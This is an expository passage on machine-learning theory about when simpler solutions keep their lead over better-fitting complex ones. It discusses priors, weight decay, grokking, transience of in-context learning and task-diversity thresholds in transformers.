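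In experiments by So and colleagues, these accidental clues helped networks learn the full rule. Networks generalised sooner when the researchers deliberately made the training data uneven in this way, even though the test data stayed the same. When the researchers balanced the data to remove the single-neighbour clues from the first update of the cells, networks took longer to fit it. A slight imbalance of labels similarly helped Nguyen and Reddy's networks learn to copy. In a Bayesian comparison, such accidents are noise that fades as n grows. But gradient descent can use them as a first step towards the rule, and a larger dataset makes that step harder to find.

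## When does the simpler solution keep its lead?

The crossover result assumes that the complex solution keeps a lower loss, that the penalty on complexity grows more slowly than the savings from a better fit, and that the network can reach the better-fitting solution. If any of these assumptions fails, the simpler solution can keep its lead for a very long time, or permanently.

### When both solutions fit equally well

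If two solutions have the same loss, the loss gap times n is zero for any n, so the posterior odds stay at their prior value. A solution that takes 10 fewer bits to describe starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour and still has those odds after a million examples. Under Watanabe's formula, a solution with a lower λ even extends its lead as n grows.

Two solutions that fit the training data equally well stay tied only if they also do equally well on everything else the data source produces. A table of memorised sums fits the training pairs as well as the rule for addition does, but it will usually fail on the next pair. The grammatical and superficial cues that Warstadt and colleagues compared were tied on all the data their source could produce, so adding ordinary training sentences could not have favoured either cue.

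Solutions with equal loss are the main exception to the claim that priors stop mattering once there is enough data. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger responds to a version of this claim about machine learning. It holds that the *inductive biases* of training (its built-in preferences among solutions) will become negligible as datasets and networks grow. He accepts the Bayesian result for solutions with a nonzero prior but denies that it carries over to large networks.

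Hubinger's evidence is *double descent*. As a network gets larger, its test error first falls, then rises near the size at which the network can only just fit every training label, and then falls again. Beyond that size, every network fits the training data perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why larger networks have lower test error. Hubinger concludes that the improvement comes from an implicit prior, set by the network's design and by gradient descent, that selects among the perfect fits.

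The prior matters when wrong functions still fit the training data. As a rough count, suppose a network can implement 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions with yes-or-no outputs, and each training label rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 900 labels, about 2¹⁰⁰ wrong functions still fit perfectly, and only the prior distinguishes them from the right one. After 1,100 labels, probably no wrong function fits. But if a larger network can implement 2²⁰⁰⁰ functions, about 2⁹⁰⁰ wrong ones still fit after the same 1,100 labels.

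A commenter on Hubinger's post makes the same point in general terms. More data reduces the influence of inductive biases when the network's size is fixed, and a larger network increases it when the dataset is fixed. So priors wash out in a fixed network as its data grows, but they may not when networks grow along with their datasets.

Hubinger limits his argument to networks with zero training error. A commenter objects that, in practice, training usually stops once performance on held-out data stops improving, and that double descent then disappears. Because the larger networks generalise better, Hubinger also infers that they must be simpler in some sense. This follows only if the implicit prior favours simplicity, which double descent alone doesn't establish.

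### A penalty that keeps pace with the data

Even with a lasting loss gap, the crossover may not come if the penalty is of a different kind. Networks usually train on an objective of the form

average loss + c × complexity

where c is a constant. In the experiments of Varma and colleagues, complexity is half the squared parameter norm and c is the strength of weight decay. The complex solution has the better score if the loss gap is larger than c times the difference in complexity. Neither side of this comparison contains n, so more data does not change the winner unless it changes the solutions themselves.

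Multiplying the objective, loss + c × complexity, by n gives n × loss + c × n × complexity, so the penalty grows as fast as the total reduction in loss from a more complex solution. A fixed Bayesian prior gives n × loss + complexity penalty. Dividing that by n gives loss + (1/n) × complexity penalty, so a fixed prior corresponds to a multiple c that shrinks as 1/n.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the more accurate solution saves 0.029 bits per toss and is 10 bits more complex. The table compares its average savings with the penalty under a fixed prior and under a constant c of 0.01.

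| Tosses (n) | Savings (bits) | Penalty with a fixed prior | Penalty with c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 344 | 10 | 10 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 10 | 1,000 |

When c is 0.01, the fair-coin solution wins at every n. When c is 0.001, the penalty is only 0.01 bits per toss, so the 60% solution wins on average at every n. With a constant c, the solutions rank as they would under a fixed prior after 1/c examples, regardless of the actual number of examples.

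For weight decay, the matching prior is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, with variance 1/(c × n). If the dataset grows fourfold and the weight decay stays the same, the curve becomes half as wide. Keeping the same prior would require dividing the weight decay by four.

In grokking, both solutions can fit the training data almost perfectly, so neither can offset a larger penalty with a much lower loss. The preference shifts because the memorising solution needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, not because the evidence outweighs a fixed prior.

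Transience is different because the memorising solution has a lower loss. If the general solution has the smaller norm, a large enough c should make it the better choice permanently, while a small c should only delay the switch. Singh and colleagues found roughly this pattern with their handwritten characters. As they increased a penalty on the squared weights, copying from the context faded more slowly, and with a large enough penalty it didn't fade during the runs they tried. They infer that copying needs a smaller norm than memorising.

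With penalties above 0.0001, copying faded again, but this time memorising did not replace it, apparently because the penalty was too strong for the network to sustain either solution. Even at the strengths that preserved copying, the network memorised little or nothing. Large language models do both, so a penalty that protects one ability by removing the other would have a serious drawback.

Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. Copying lasted longer when they penalised the multilayer perceptrons (where earlier work had located stored facts) or the layers that process the images. It still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, which copying uses to look back at the context. This is compatible with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which penalising the copying part makes copying fade. Whether regularisation preserves in-context learning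 therefore depends on which solution it penalises more.

The timing of the penalty can also matter, which a comparison of finished solutions doesn't capture. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained transformers for 20,000 steps and applied weight decay during only 5,000 of them, at four times the usual strength to keep the total the same. Applying it during the first 5,000 steps gave 15% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input, no better than without weight decay. Starting it between steps 2,500 and 12,500 worked about as well as applying it throughout, which gave 91%.

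The earliest of these successful windows ended at step 7,500, so the networks kept the general solution for another 12,500 steps without a penalty. One explanation is that both solutions fitted the training data about equally well, so switching back would have improved the fit very little.

Removing weight decay does not always remove the preference for the general solution. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a two-layer network trained without weight decay on 80% of the examples in a modular addition task reached perfect test accuracy. Memorising that many examples is inefficient, so the weaker preference that Varma and colleagues attribute to gradient descent may be enough to favour the general solution. According to the 2026 paper, weight decay plays a supporting role by simplifying the network's internal representations.

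### When the crossover lies beyond the end of training

A small loss gap can have the same practical effect as no gap. Suppose the solution that memorises T tasks has a complexity penalty 40 nats larger than the general solution's, and a loss 0.001 nats lower per effective example. The memorising solution then needs 40,000 effective examples to catch up. With the illustrative values used earlier for the time of transience (γ = 1 and α = 0.5), this takes 1.6 billion training steps, far more than researchers have used in these experiments.

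How the tasks are distributed also affects the delay. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and the other with 1,600. Copying faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each one appeared less often. When they kept the number of characters fixed but made some moderately more common than others, copying emerged much later and then faded slowly. With an extreme imbalance, it never emerged. They suggest that the many rare words in natural language may explain why nobody had documented transience in large language models by 2023.

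Researchers disagree about whether having enough tasks only delays the switch or prevents it entirely. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on in-context regression with eight coefficients per task. They varied the number of tasks, T, up to about a million, then doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without changing the tasks.

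The extra sequences moved the networks away from ridge regression, the general solution, when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. At 32,768 tasks, training with the largest batch size provided more than 15,000 sequences per task, so a shortage of examples per task is not an obvious explanation.

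A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. This threshold stayed the same when Raventós and colleagues extended training from 500,000 steps to 2 million. Up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression rose as the number of tasks to the power of 0.47, so quadrupling the tasks made that step only about 1.9 times later. Above 1,024 tasks, the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Raventós and colleagues take this sudden break as a sign that the networks learn differently above the threshold, but they acknowledge that every run was finite and used a declining learning rate.

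The break is less decisive than it looks, because the delay need not follow a power law. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula and Gibson and colleagues' fitted curve both allow the delay to rise towards infinity, and a steep enough rise would look like a break in any run of limited length. But a loss gap that shrinks to zero is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two solutions still made clearly different predictions at the threshold.

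Wurgaft and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution. They examined regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, which kept the general solution throughout 100,000 steps. These networks moved closer to both solutions, but faster towards the memorising one, so the relative distance kept shifting in its favour. They think these networks would probably shift away from the general solution eventually, though it might take very long training.

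The two sets of measurements are compatible. Part of a network's distance from the general solution lies in the direction of the memorising solution, and the rest is error unrelated to either. The table shows a hypothetical example in which the squared distance between the two solutions is 100, and a network gradually moves towards memorising while its unrelated error shrinks.

| Share of the way to memorising | Unrelated squared error | Squared distance to general | Squared distance to memorising |
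|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 21 | 101 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 69 |
| 40% | 1 | 17 | 37 |

Between the first two rows, the network gets closer to the general solution even though it is already moving towards the memorising one. Its distance from the general solution starts to rise only later, so a shrinking distance to ridge regression does not show that a network will never memorise. Relative distance, which Wurgaft and colleagues calculate from squared errors in regression, removes the unrelated error and gives the share in the first column.

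But Wurgaft and colleagues have not shown that it will. Their task counts of 256 and 512 are far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported, although the networks and training lengths also differed. At a constant learning rate, their networks often levelled off before fully memorising, so a network that is slowly moving towards memorisation may never fully reach it. A more direct test would be to calculate relative distance for networks trained on 32,768 tasks or more in the setting of Raventós and colleagues.

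The dispute is partly about what counts as Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call the persistence of ridge regression non-Bayesian because memorising gives the best predictions on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a learner that prefers simple solutions can rationally choose the general solution. In Carroll and colleagues' account, training may depart from Bayesian behaviour by failing to make a switch that the posterior would eventually make.

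Weight decay can also help the simpler, general solution keep its lead. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell steadily, as expected if a stronger penalty lets the general solution win despite a larger loss gap, but the networks also performed worse. A threshold appeared even without weight decay, so they suggest that training contains some implicit regularisation. If that regularisation grows in proportion to n, as a constant penalty does, the networks might never switch to the complex solution, but nobody has measured how it scales.

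Carroll and colleagues consider whether some of their networks kept ridge regression only because training was too short. If so, the step at which a network did best on new tasks should have moved close to the end of training as T approached the threshold. Even with 512 tasks, that step came less than a quarter of the way through. This is evidence against the explanation, but the networks may still have been drifting very slowly towards memorising when training ended.

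### Solutions that a network cannot represent or find

A solution that a network cannot represent has a prior of zero, so it can never win. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity as another possible cause of their threshold. Storage alone seems unlikely to be the limit, because their 256 tasks contain only 2,048 coefficients and the network has 2.65 million weights. But the network must also compare each sequence with all the stored tasks, which may be harder than storing them. Smaller versions of the network had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity probably plays some part.

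Raventós and colleagues found a similar but limited effect. Making their four-layer network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the eight-layer one wider did not. To test whether the networks were memorising tasks imprecisely, they also replaced each stored task in the memorising solution with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this blurred version, so imprecise memory alone does not explain their performance.

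The strongest evidence for a limit on capacity comes from Gibson and colleagues, who inferred a storage limit for their Markov-chain networks. Their analysis suggests that above this limit a network cannot reliably retrieve even some of the training chains. They therefore expect the general solution to last indefinitely, but this remains a hypothesis because every run was finite.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar divide in a simplified model. With 10 tasks, the training loss fell close to zero while the test loss rose, but with 100 tasks the test loss fell throughout training. Training error also increased with the number of tasks, which suggests that the model could no longer fit them all. In such a model, the general solution can keep its lead because the model cannot learn the alternative that would fit the training data better.

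Extra width can help either solution, depending on which part of the network is widened. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the multilayer perceptrons, and their networks memorised more. Singh and colleagues widened the *embedding*, the list of numbers that carries information between layers, and copying faded more slowly. They had expected this result if copying and memorising compete for space there. When they trained networks on data that only one method could solve, the extra width consistently helped memorising but not copying, so the slower fading is more likely due to less competition than to better copying.

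A network may also be able to represent the better-fitting solution without finding it. Raventós and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of trained networks. Networks trained on many tasks appeared to lie in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks. High loss separated that region from networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. A network that has settled on the general solution might therefore have to pass through higher loss before it could memorise, although a curved path might avoid the barrier.

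Carroll and colleagues suggest that networks may also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning. In their experiments, the threshold roughly coincided with a period when λ declined in nearly all the networks. Earlier research on a similar but smaller transformer found that during such a decline, many weights in several parts of the network collapsed towards zero. If the same happened here, a network that had not begun to memorise by then might have been much less able to do so later. Carroll and colleagues do not firmly conclude which of these causes is responsible.

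Turnbull and Simon see the general solution as an early approximation to the memorising one, so in their view it persists because learning is unfinished. They add that even the best stopping point usually falls short of the true general solution. Yet above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks ended up about as accurate as one trained on unlimited tasks. Both results can hold only if the shortfall becomes very small when there are many tasks.

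Researchers could separate some of these causes by starting above the threshold with a network that has already memorised the tasks, much as the ungrokking experiments started with networks that had already generalised. If nobody can construct such a network with a lower training loss than ridge regression, capacity is probably the limit. If one exists and keeps memorising during further training, ordinary training must be failing to find that solution. If it switches to ridge regression, training must favour the general solution strongly enough to outweigh its worse fit.
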